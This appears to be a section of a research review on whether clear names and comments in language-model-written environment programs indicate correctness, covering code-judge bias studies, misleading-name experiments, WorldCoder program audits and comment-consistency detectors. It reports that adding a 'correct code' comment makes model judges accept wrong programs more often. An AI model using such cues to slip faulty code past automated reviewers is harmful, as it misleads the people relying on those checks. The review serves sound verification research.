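Many developers now ask a language model to judge code when they have no tests for it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested how easily these verdicts change. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems from a programming contest, with one correct and one wrong solution to each. They removed all comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour. Some changes added a comment, such as a note that the author was an expert or a beginner. Others replaced the variable names with random letters or added functions that the program never calls.

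The table gives results for Python with three of the six judges. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct programs the judge accepted, and the second is the percentage of wrong programs it rejected.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 63.1 | 79.7 / 63.5 | 64.2 / 80.7 |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2 / 51.0 | 88.1 / 51.8 | 82.8 / 65.3 |
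| Random variable names | 87.3 / 55.4 | 84.3 / 51.8 | 73.0 / 69.0 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 60.5 / 82.5 | 68.8 / 76.5 | 48.7 / 85.5 |

The comment "correct code" made all three judges more likely to accept both correct and wrong programs. Random names did too, although unreadable code might be expected to arouse suspicion. Comments describing the wrong task had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o rejected about 40 percent of the correct programs, up from 15 percent.

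To separate a judge's skill from its leniency, we can subtract the share of wrong programs it accepts from the share of correct programs it accepts. For GPT-4o, the difference is 84.7 − 36.9 = 47.8 points on the unchanged programs, 43.2 with the "correct code" comment and 43.0 with the wrong task description. The comments therefore changed GPT-4o's leniency much more than its ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's difference fell further with the wrong task description, from 44.9 to 34.2 points.

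This matters for two patterns in the corridor table, text errors and masked errors. A correct program with a comment that describes the wrong task has a text error, and these judges often rejected such programs. In a masked error, the program is wrong but the comment describes the right task. Moon and colleagues did not test that combination. The closest case they tested was a wrong program with the comment "correct code", which the judges accepted more often than the same program without the comment. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove the biases.

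All six judges are now outdated, and a current model would probably do much better on beginners' contest problems. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, April 2026) reports a related audit, but it also used fairly weak judges, including a Qwen model with three billion parameters. The judges had to choose the better of two candidates. Zhao and colleagues changed only the prompt around the candidates, for example by presenting one as a refined version or by adding distracting material. Cues that favoured one candidate raised accuracy when that candidate was the better one and lowered it, often by a lot, when it was not. With a judge based on one of OpenAI's GPT models, a distraction cut accuracy at choosing between sets of tests from 77.46 to 62.51 percent.

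An automatic reviewer of environment programs could easily encounter such cues. After thirty rounds of refinement, a system might show the reviewer the latest draft labelled as the improved version, which could make the reviewer favour it more even if the last revision fixed nothing.

### Models reading wrong names

A judge's verdict depends partly on how strict it is, so it is useful to test separately whether names change how a model interprets the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (September 2026) did this with a set of renaming experiments called Face/Off. In one of them, a model reads a function and chooses which of two descriptions fits it. In the misleading version, the function's names are taken from another function, which the wrong description fits, so a model that relies on the names will choose incorrectly.

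| Model | Original names | Placeholders such as `var0` | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

For three of the four models, placeholder names made almost no difference, so the other information in the code was enough to choose the right description. The models made mistakes when the names suggested a different answer. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists an earlier study with a similar result. In that study, both random and misleading names hurt code search and duplicate code detection, and misleading names were often worse.

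Misleading names also affected code that the models wrote. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the beginning of a function that computes how far numbers lie from their average, but named it `even_odd_count`. Although the existing line computed an average, the model went on to count even and odd numbers. When the names were placeholders, it finished the function correctly. A model that revises an environment program could make the same mistake after reading a wrong name in an earlier draft.

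But some renamings barely mattered. In another test, Shen and colleagues asked the models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, when nearby code already settled the answer. Renaming only that variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points. A wrong name seems to mislead most when the reader has to summarise a whole function, and least when one or two nearby lines are enough. In a task where the models summarised code, warning them that names might be wrong, or telling them to replace the names before answering, closed only part of the gap.

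These models are also old, and results on newer ones are mixed. Le and colleagues gave the students' questions to seven small open models. The best of them, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8 percent with the original names, 64.2 with meaningless ones and 51.8 with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B fell from 45.0 to 34.2 percent. The other five were right less than a quarter of the time in every version, so they had little accuracy to lose. In a separate set of 50 problems, misleading names did not consistently make the models more confident in their wrong answers. Compared with meaningless names, confidence fell on 26 problems and rose on 24.

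*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested larger models on predicting the output of short Python functions. The study renamed everything using common names drawn at random from popular Python projects, so the new names were out of place but did not point to any particular wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed, from 99.24 to 98.37 percent. GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.20 to 93.88 percent, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24 to 75.75 percent.

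The fall in GPT-5.2's score is weak evidence about the effect of names. The model scored about as low, 76.40 percent, when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and rearranged the code without changing its behaviour. It scored 79.61 percent when they changed only the inputs. Adding instructions about types and error messages to the prompt cut its score on the unchanged problems from 99.12 to 76.17 percent. Its near-perfect score may have depended on the exact form of a benchmark that it had seen in training.

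In the most relevant test, Guzmán Lorenzo's initial trials with readable code, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected misleading names every time, although it often kept them when restoring scrambled code. GPT-5.2 has had several successors since December 2025, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The large drops in older models are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would misread a short program. They are better evidence of the kind of mistake to look for, an answer that fits the names but not the code.

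### Three reviews of the corridor program

None of these experiments used environment programs, so what follows is inference. Suppose three reviewers receive the rulebook and the faulty corridor program. The program has a comment that the key is used up, but the code never removes it.

A hurried reviewer would probably accept the program. The reviewer would go through the rules in order and look for something in the program that matches each one. The rule that the door needs a key matches an `if` statement, and the rule that the key is used up matches the comment. Without the comment, nothing would match that rule, and the reviewer might notice the gap, as the participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment did when a condition was plainly missing. The comment could therefore make the error harder to find by taking the place of the missing line, although the experiment did not find a significant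 effect of this kind.

Someone who traced the code carefully would probably find the error if they chose the right case. When the player starts in cell 3 with the key and moves right, `cell` becomes 4 and `has_key` is true. The program enters the door's block, skips the early return because the player has the key, and leaves the coins unchanged. It then returns a state with `has_key` still true, but the rulebook requires it to be false. Someone who traced only the first move to the left would find nothing wrong. The students in Nguyen and colleagues' study gave the right output only about 40 percent of the time even with the original names, so tracing by hand is not reliable either, although the corridor function is simpler than most of the functions in that study.

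A model judge from the time of GPT-4o might well accept the program, since a reassuring comment made such judges more lenient. A strong model from 2026 would probably find a missing line in a function this short. It would be more likely to do so if asked for the exact state after the player enters cell 4, which requires tracing the values, than if asked whether the program looks correct. In a program of several hundred lines, even a strong judge might not pick the right case to trace.

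The same reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct program. The version of the corridor that calls the door an enemy and the key a life predicts every move correctly, but a hurried reviewer might reject it as a program for another game. An older model judge might too, as GPT-4o did with many correct programs when their comments described the wrong task. The tracer would find that each value changes as the rulebook requires and would only need to correct the names.

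## Whether readability reflects the program or the writer's style

Researchers often give readability as a reason to write world models as code. They usually mean that people can find out what the program will do by reading it. The claim that clear writing is a sign of a correct program is different and needs its own evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. Reviewers can accept a faulty program because its names and comments read well.

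### What the developers claimed

Tang and colleagues argued in their WorldCoder paper that writing knowledge as code "allows auditing the system's knowledge", because programming languages are designed for people to read. They measured how quickly the agent learned and how often it succeeded, but did not test whether anyone could audit its programs.

Dainese and colleagues call code "precise, fast, reliable and interpretable", in contrast to a language model that predicts each next state itself. They count a program as correct if it reproduces every recorded transition, and they score partial success as

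A = (1/N) Σ (⅓·[s′ correct] + ⅓·[r correct] + ⅓·[d correct]),

where N is the number of recorded transitions, s′ is the next state, r is the reward and d records whether the episode has ended. Each bracket is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score measures precision, but nothing in it depends on how the program reads. "Interpretable" is therefore an assumption about code in general and not a finding about these programs.

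Lehrach and colleagues claim verifiability as a benefit, "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". The benefit they describe is mostly for the planner, which can call a function to list the legal moves instead of guessing them. If the function is wrong, the planner gets a wrong list. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe code world models as artifacts that people can inspect, replay and verify independently of the language model. They also point out that each research group verifies its environments in its own way, with no shared standard for correctness.

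These claims are reasonable as comparisons with neural networks, since a network that predicts the next state has no line a reader could identify as the rule for a locked door. And none of these researchers argues that a readable program must be correct.

### Auditing the printed programs

Tang and colleagues print several of the programs GPT-4 wrote for WorldCoder, so readers can check the comments against the code. In the program for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, comments introduce each step, such as checking for a wall or a second box behind the first, and the code does what they describe. The agent built this program over its first 50 actions. Tang and colleagues think GPT-4 almost surely knew Sokoban from its training, so the clear explanations may come more from that knowledge than from anything the agent observed.

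The names and comments in the program for AlfWorld, a simulated household, are much less reliable. According to its docstring, `move_and_pickup` moves the agent to an object and then picks the object up. The code never moves the agent, and it picks up the object only if the agent is already there.

The code for heating is more misleading. A function called `move_and_heat_with_microwave` takes the agent to the microwave, checks that it is holding the object and marks the object as hot. It reads well, but nothing calls it. When the agent heats something, the program instead calls `move_and_heat`, which contains only a comment that refers to a "similar implementation as before" and the statement `pass`, which does nothing. The program then returns no next state, so a plan that involves heating cannot continue. WorldCoder did learn to heat objects in some tasks, and the printed program may come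 from a different run. But a reader trying to learn how heating works would find the finished function first and could easily stop there.

Some of the text in this program is not about the household. One comment describes "correcting and optimizing" the code, and one docstring begins with "Refactored". These look like GPT-4's replies to a revision request, left in the program.

The final program for a MiniGrid task contains a subtler case. Its function `check_no_obstacle_between` is supposed to check for walls and closed doors between the agent and an item. It runs this check `min(abs(dx), abs(dy))` times, where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances. The program uses the function only for the cell directly in front of the agent, so one distance is always 0, the check never runs and the function always returns true. This is harmless, since nothing can stand between neighbouring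 cells. But if a programmer reused the function for an item three cells away in a straight line, the agent could reach through walls.

WorldCoder's design also complicates the word "knowledge". Its programs have to meet two conditions. Write T for the program's transition function and R for its reward function. Then

φ₁: T(s, a) = s′ and R(s, a, s′) = (r, d) for every recorded step;

φ₂: inside the program, some sequence of actions leads from the start to a positive reward.

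The second condition makes the agent explore. Until the agent has earned a reward, though, GPT-4 can meet this condition only by guessing how to get one. In the printed example, it guessed that the agent picks up a key by standing on it. The agent tried to step onto the key, failed, and revised the program. GPT-4 had written the guess in the same plain code as the rules for turning left and right, which the agent had observed. Tang and colleagues label the imagined rules in their commentary, but the code has no such labels, so an auditor reading it could have learned what the agent was assuming but not which assumptions it had tested.

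### World models for experts to audit

Some proposals for AI safety depend on people being able to audit a world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose proving that an AI system meets a safety specification, using a mathematical model of how the system affects the world. Such a proof is only as good as the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, behaviour that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

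(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 0.1 percent and 100 steps, this is about 90 percent. Reading a clearly written program is not enough to determine ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could offer. A trained simulator that nobody can read is at Level 1, a model that human experts have fully audited is at Level 3, and one with a formal proof linking it to the laws of physics is at Level 4. They expect that a program written by a language model could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how far people audit it. Readable code makes the audit easier but does not raise the level by itself.

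Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that such programs may be "interpretable by default" if the language model learned from code by human programmers. This is a good reason to expect familiar names and tidy functions, but these are matters of style, and a program with the wrong rules would be just as likely to have them. Dalrymple and colleagues name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges.

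Later work has put more weight on proof. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists verifiable program synthesis and world models with formal guarantees among its priorities. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned models that people can analyse formally as well as use for prediction.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on Dalrymple's ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that the programme no longer needed to fund specialised ones. It would instead build broader tools for mathematical assurance, including a trusted proof checker that accepts a program only if it is correct in every case, not just the test cases.

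The programme's May 2026 plan would change what people read. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, expects that as automatic proofs spread, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, so people will have to audit these. The planned tools would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and would store programs as structured objects instead of source files. These are still goals. They also leave an old problem unsolved. If the specification for the corridor omits the rule about the key, a program that never uses up the key can still have a valid proof.

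### Lexical and structural readability

A program's readability can be lexical, which comes from what its names, docstrings and comments suggest, or structural, which comes from short functions, explicit conditions and few special cases. Consistent renaming can destroy lexical readability but doesn't affect structural readability. In the version of the corridor program with single-letter names, a reader can learn almost nothing about doors or keys but can still easily follow the few lines of code.

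Structure is more closely connected to behaviour because Python runs it. If a short function tests one condition, a reader can work out what it does by following both outcomes, which isn't possible with a comment about the same condition. Structure can still mislead, as the unused heating function shows, because a tidy function affects behaviour only if the program calls it. Tidiness is also partly a habit, and a language model that has learned to write short functions will write them for wrong rules as well.

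Nguyen and colleagues' experiment with students allows a rough comparison of names and structure, because the researchers also changed the structure of the code that some students saw. They cut it into pieces and put them in a loop, where a counter determined which piece ran next. Meaningless names alone lowered the students' accuracy from 40.5 to 38.7 percent. According to the breakdown by Le and colleagues, the altered structure alone lowered it to 34.2 percent, and both changes together lowered it to 31.1 percent. This suggests that structure mattered more than names, but with so few answers the differences could be chance.

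### Taking the names away

*When Names Disappear* (October 2025) offers a way to measure how much a reader depends on names. The researchers changed the names in a program without changing its behaviour, then asked language models to summarise it. A model that can still describe the program's purpose must be inferring it from the structure or recalling it from memory. The programs were Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark, which resemble ordinary software, and contest solutions from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o scored the summaries from 0 to 100. Each cell below gives the score for the original names, then the score for the changed ones.

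| Summary of | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| Single method | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| Contest program | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

All four models did much worse on whole classes without the original names, and GPT-4o's score fell by almost 29 points. One of the classes implements Minesweeper, so it closely resembles an environment program. With the original names, GPT-4o's description identified the game and covered its setup, play and winning conditions. With the changed names, the code still contained every rule a planner would need, but GPT-4o's description went through it line by line, listing updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells, and never identified the game.

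The contest summaries barely changed, but the names in the contest programs held less information to remove. The typical variable name was about two characters long, compared with eight in the ClassEval classes. Contest programs also tend to use standard algorithms that a model can recognise from their structure. An invented board game has no standard algorithm, so the names in its program probably matter about as much as they do in the ClassEval classes.

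A poor summary of a program can still be useful for auditing it. GPT-4o's line-by-line account of Minesweeper misses the point of the program, but it might help someone checking the rules more than a confident statement that the program plays Minesweeper. A model could make that statement even if the program had a wrong rule.

The researchers also asked the models to predict a program's exact output, which should not require knowing its purpose. They kept only complicated programs (37 classes and 96 contest solutions) and ran each test five times. The four renaming schemes replaced the original names with numbered placeholders, strings of lookalike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers.

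| Programs and model | Original | Placeholders | Lookalikes | Unrelated terms | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes: GPT-4o | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Classes: Qwen3-Coder | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| Classes: DeepSeek V3 | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Classes: Llama 4 | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| Contest: GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
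| Contest: Qwen3-Coder | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| Contest: DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Contest: Llama 4 | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons, but many of the drops were small, and one class out of 37 makes a difference of 2.7 points. On the contest programs, lookalike names lowered every model's accuracy the most, while misleading names lowered it by 0.6 to 5.5 points. Some of the loss may therefore come from the difficulty of telling similar strings apart rather than from the loss of meaning.

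Memorization explains another part of the effect. In the test with changed outputs, GPT-4o still gave the old answer for 13 contest programs with their original names, 5 with lookalike names and 2 with misleading names. Recalling an old answer can raise a model's score on a benchmark but would not help it understand a new game.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2025, so the size of these effects is out of date. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, hardly lost any accuracy when Spiess and colleagues renamed everything in short functions. But *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) found that models still often rely on names and common idioms. The same method would work on current models and human reviewers, with environment programs instead of general software.

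### Notes a model writes for itself

A model's style can vary greatly between kinds of writing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote in two settings. In the standard test, a model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game, and Astra developed a shorthand for them. In one game it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, a plan for three changes to two coloured mechanisms. Another note, `9−=(39,4)`, records where the control for one operation is on the screen.

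In the other setting, Astra could write and run code, and it gave its files plain names. For a maze game with guards, it wrote `maze_solver.py` and then added `combat_solver.py` and `patrol_solver.py`. It used `sync_state.py` to check its predictions against the game.

One explanation is that Astra's style depends on the intended reader. Only Astra had to use the notes, whereas models have mostly seen source code written for others to read. If this is right, the plain names in a code world model may be there because programs normally have them, and they are weak evidence of how well the language model understood the game.

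ARC Prize did not set out to test this, and the notes and files differ in other ways. Astra may have kept its notes short to save space, and only the files required names. ARC Prize published the file names but not the code, which may be as terse as the notes. The shorthand also does not indicate poor understanding. Astra scored 62.7 percent on non-public games while relying on its notes, and the plan for the two mechanisms, though its wording is hard to read, is clearly structured and gives the exact order and amounts.

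### How much good text should count

We can state the question about evidence precisely. Let C mean that a program is correct and T that its text reads well. Bayes' rule gives

P(C | T) / P(not C | T) = P(C) / P(not C) × P(T | C) / P(T | not C).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Good text is evidence of correctness only to the extent that it is more common in correct programs than in wrong ones. If nearly every program reads well, the ratio is close to 1 and good text is almost no evidence of correctness.

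Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of the programs that pass an acceptance test are correct, and that the text reads well in 95 percent of the correct programs and 90 percent of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so text that reads well raises the odds of correctness from 2.33 to 2.46, and the probability from 70 to about 71 percent. The next table keeps the 70 and 95 percent fixed and varies the share of wrong programs that read well.

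| Wrong programs that read well | Chance of being correct after good text | Chance of being correct after bad text |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 71% | 54% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 30% | 88% | 14% |

In the 90 percent row, bad text is much more informative than good text. Bad text is rare, but it is twice as common on wrong programs as on correct ones, so finding it halves the odds that the program is correct. A confused comment is therefore a good reason for a reviewer to look further, though a clear comment is hardly any reason to stop.

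After the first few good comments, further ones add very little evidence, because the same model wrote them all, probably with the same habits. If twenty good comments were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, together they would raise the probability from 70 to about 87 percent.

No one has measured this ratio for code world models, but there are reasons to expect it to be low, at least for the general impression that a program reads well. Scores based on behaviour don't directly reward true comments, and an acceptance test removes many of the programs with obvious faults. The wrong programs that remain often lack a rule that seldom applies, and the surrounding text can still read well without it.

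### The case for trusting the text

Names in human code usually describe what the code does. *When Names Disappear* supports this, because the original names would not have improved its summaries so much if most names had been false. Language models learned from such code, and may have learned to choose accurate names as well as tidy ones. Names written out of habit can still be good evidence of what a function does if the writer tends to work that out first. They are poor evidence only if the same words would appear whatever the code did.

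A low overall rate of mismatch does not settle whether accurate names and comments are evidence that a program is correct. Suppose that 5 percent of programs are wrong and 2 percent have misleading names or comments. If all the misleading text is in wrong programs, 40 percent of wrong programs have it, and accurate text multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. If the misleading text is spread evenly over right and wrong programs, accurate text does not change the odds. The rate of 1.7 percent for coding agents' pull requests is compatible with either case.

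The text can also be useful when it is unreliable, because it gives the reader a stated intention to compare with the code. In the AlfWorld program, the name `move_and_pickup` and its docstring show that something is wrong, because the agent never moves. Without them, the reader would see only a function that requires the agent and the object to be in the same place, which could well be the rule. This helps only readers who check the code, and someone who relies on the docstring alone is worse off than if it had not been there.

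Even a false name can be informative, because it may reveal how the model interpreted the environment. The corridor program wrongly calls the yellow squares "lives", but all its predictions are correct, so no test of its behaviour would expose the misinterpretation. A variable called `x` would have hidden it too, whereas "lives" reveals it and suggests what might go wrong if the model extends the program to a new level.

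A wrong name may be left over from an earlier version of the code and not reflect what the model currently believes. Guzmán Lorenzo found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept the name "attraction" for a repulsive force while describing the force correctly in the same answer. A reader who finds a wrong name can treat it as a hypothesis and test it by running the program in a situation where the name and the code imply different results.

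## Checking the text against the behaviour

Readers can test a comment in a code world model because the program runs. Six checks are available, from hiding the text while someone reads the code to building a test for each rule. No one appears to have tried them on environment programs with known errors, so the accuracy figures below come from ordinary software and textbook exercises. The results for the corridor program are worked out by hand.

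Most existing tools read a function's docstring but not the comments inside it. In the faulty corridor program, only a comment mentions that the key is used up, so a developer would have to give the tools that comment as well. The corridor results assume that the developer has done this.

### Reviewing the code without its names

A script makes a copy of the code, deletes the comments and docstrings, and replaces the names with placeholders. The reviewer writes down what the code does, ideally with one line for each field of the state, before seeing the original. Nobody needs to run the copy, so the script can also replace labels that the environment requires, such as "has_key".

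If the reviewer's account differs from the original text, the program has a masked error, a text error or a three-way split. In a shared error, the account matches the text, so the reviewer can find the error only by also checking the rulebook. For the corridor program, the reviewer would write that the key's field never changes, which contradicts the comment.

When Avidan and Feitelson's readers started without names, they avoided being misled by the two misleading methods but took much longer over some of the others. Removing only the comments seems to do less harm. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked language models to write postconditions, which are formal statements that must be true whenever a function finishes, for 420 Python and Java functions from open-source projects. GPT-5 got 52.0 percent right when it saw the code and its comments, and 49.3 percent when it saw the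 code alone. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 65.0 and 64.5 percent. The researchers had already removed obvious mismatches from the comments, so these small drops came from losing mostly accurate comments.

### Comparing two descriptions

A language model can take the reviewer's place by describing the stripped code and then, in a separate request, judging whether the description matches the docstring. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) includes this among six checks on a program's code, docstring and formal annotations. In another of the six, GPT-4 writes new code from the docstring, and a script compares its outputs with those of the original code on five inputs.

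The experiment used 60 short textbook programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Each program was damaged in several ways. The table shows how many programs two of the checks rejected in a single attempt.

| Damage to the program | Describe the code and compare texts | Rewrite the code and compare outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 18% |
| Wrong docstring (a text error) | 95% | 65% |
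| Wrong code and annotations, correct docstring (a masked error) | 72% | 97% |

Comparing texts missed more than a quarter of the masked errors. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 often overlooked information missing from one of two docstrings when the two did not contradict each other. Comparing outputs caught nearly all the masked errors but rejected correct programs more often, mainly because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. All six checks together rejected every damaged program and accepted 75 percent of the correct ones. A current model would write better Dafny, but these programs were much simpler than most games, and each docstring determined exactly one answer for every input.

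The error in the corridor program is an omission, so a developer could easily miss it when comparing a model's description of the code with the comment. The model might report that the function moves the player, blocks the door without a key and collects coins, which is all true and consistent with the comment. The developer could instead ask the model to list when each field changes. A correct list would show that the key field never changes, which would contradict the comment.

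An error that appears in both the code and its text also passes this check. Sun and colleagues left out the case where someone changes the code, docstring and annotations consistently, because the result may be a correct program for another task.

### Turning sentences into assertions

A comment can also become a test. For the comment about the key, the test could be:

```python
def key_rule_holds(after):
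    """Passing the door uses up the key."""
    return after["cell"] != 4 or not after["has_key"]
```

A script calls this function after every simulated move. From the start of the game, "right" takes the player to cell 4 with the key still in hand, so the function returns false and exposes the missing line. The same check would also catch an error in the text, though a failed assertion doesn't show whether the comment or the code is wrong. To check the comment in the three-way split that the key works twice and then breaks, a test has to count how many times the player goes through the door.

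Language models have been able to write such tests for several years, but many of the tests are weak. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the docstrings of 164 small Python problems. When they asked for a simple assertion about one aspect of a function, 77 percent of the answers were correct, and the correct ones caught 52 percent of faulty programs on average. When they asked for an assertion covering the function's full behaviour, 63 percent were correct, and those caught 85 percent. In a sample they labelled, the most common kind of assertion checked a value's type, and these caught 27 percent. In the corridor, a test that `has_key` is either true or false would pass even when the value was wrong.

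Zhang and Zhai used a stricter standard, counting a set of postconditions as complete only if it accepted the original function and rejected every faulty version, about 24 per function.

| What the model saw | GPT-5: correct | GPT-5: complete | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 43.4% | 17.7% | 59.3% | 15.0% |
| Code only | 49.3% | 29.0% | 64.5% | 23.4% |
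| Both | 52.0% | 29.8% | 65.0% | 23.7% |

Both models did worst when given only the comments, but this check needs that setting because a model that is also given the code may write an assertion that matches the code's mistake. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) gives the same warning about tools that derive specifications from code.

Zhang and Zhai also looked at 50 faulty versions that correct postconditions had failed to reject. In 16 percent of these cases, the postconditions left part of an object's state unconstrained, as would happen if no assertion mentioned `has_key`. In 34 percent of a sample of incorrect postconditions, the model had invented a requirement. For example, one comment described removing repeated and trailing underscores from text, but Claude's assertion also banned leading ones. Claude's rate of complete answers from code alone fell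 from 39 percent for functions under 20 lines to 8 percent for those of 40 lines or more. This drop matters for code world models because `apply_action` holds most of the rules.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but the assertions themselves still need testing. Prasetya and colleagues asked 24 models to write full conditions on the inputs and outputs of 40 programs, and no model got them all right. Automatically generated tests exposed some wrong answers that the researchers' own tests had accepted.

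Conditions on inputs help prevent false alarms. In the corridor, `apply_action` returns cell −1 if the player moves left from cell 0, so an assertion that the cell is between 0 and 5 would fail. The program isn't wrong, though, because `legal_actions` never offers that move. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports that when language models also wrote such input conditions, an automatic verifier found 14 real bugs with significantly fewer false alarms.

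### Detectors of inconsistent comments

Some tools take a function with its documentation and report whether they conflict. Asking a language model to do this with an ordinary prompt works badly. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) reports that models prompted this way flagged over 90 percent of functions, often because the documentation left out some detail of the code. The paper's tool, also called DocPrism, asks separately about documented behaviour that the code lacks, behaviour that contradicts the documentation, and behaviour that the documentation omits. It then ignores the omissions. The missing line in the corridor program belongs to the first category, which DocPrism calls an over-promise.

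DocPrism flagged 17 percent of 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, and 63 percent of the flagged functions had a real inconsistency. So at least 11 percent of all the functions in this well-maintained software had a mistake in the code or the documentation. Features missing from the code made up 30 percent of the confirmed inconsistencies. In a separate, fully labelled sample of 52 functions, DocPrism found 71 percent of the inconsistent ones, but there were only about seven. About a third of its false alarms happened because the model could not tell what another function did. An environment program that uses up the key in a helper function could cause the same mistake.

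A detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test set. C4RLLaMA, an older tool, had a precision of 0.83 on a benchmark that pairs old comments with new code, so 83 percent of its warnings were right. When tested on 500 functions as they appear in real Java projects, it flagged all of them, and its precision was 0.08.

Lee, An and Yoo (2025), in *METAMON*, avoid asking a model to interpret the code. Their tool records what a function returns and asks a language model whether each result fits the documentation. It also asks about the opposite result, to check that the model's answers are consistent. The tool found 48 percent of the inconsistencies with a precision of 0.72, but half of the 9,482 test cases were inconsistent. These figures imply false alarms on about 19 percent of consistent cases. If only 11 percent of cases were inconsistent and the tool made errors at the same rates,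 its precision would be

(0.11 × 0.48) / (0.11 × 0.48 + 0.89 × 0.19) ≈ 0.24.

*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to reduce false alarms. One example is a Java function, `startsWithAny`, that was wrongly documented as ignoring case. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-mini usually found no inconsistency, because the comparison happens several function calls away.

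CASCADE turns documentation into tests of the form "if this condition holds, then this happens" and runs them on the existing code. If any fail, a language model writes a new implementation from the same documentation. The tool reports an inconsistency only if the new code passes at least one test that the old code fails, and fails none that the old code passes. It found 13 previously unknown inconsistencies in open-source projects, and developers have since fixed ten. In the corridor example, the test would require the key to be gone after the player enters cell 4. The existing function would fail, and a new one written from the comment would probably pass, so the tool would report the error.

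Other detectors compare successive versions of a function. *Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, 2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, up to 13.54 percent higher than those of earlier models. These detectors can't check a first draft, but they could check the revisions made during refinement.

Correcting a comment automatically is riskier than flagging it. The tool by Ge and colleagues rewrites comments to fit changed code, which helps only if the code is right. In the corridor program, such a rewrite could replace the correct comment with one in which the player keeps the key. The masked error would become a shared error, and the program would pass all the checks described so far.

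### Validating names before showing them

A short name is harder to turn into an assertion than a sentence is. Nazari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Explanations for Program Synthesizers*, found another way to test one. They worked with programs from DreamCoder, a system that builds programs from examples of inputs and outputs and gives functions names such as `g1`. Their tool, NomNom, works as follows:

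1. It runs the program on the examples and records what goes into and comes out of the function.
2. A language model proposes a name, using the code and these records.
3. A second model sees only the proposed name and the types of the inputs and output, and writes a function to match.
4. The tool puts the new function in place of the old one. If the whole program still gives the right answers on the examples, it accepts the name. Otherwise it tries again, up to 20 times.

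The second model never sees the original code, so it can't copy the name's supposed meaning from it. This may explain why the method works better than telling a model to verify names in place, which failed in Guzmán Lorenzo's experiments.

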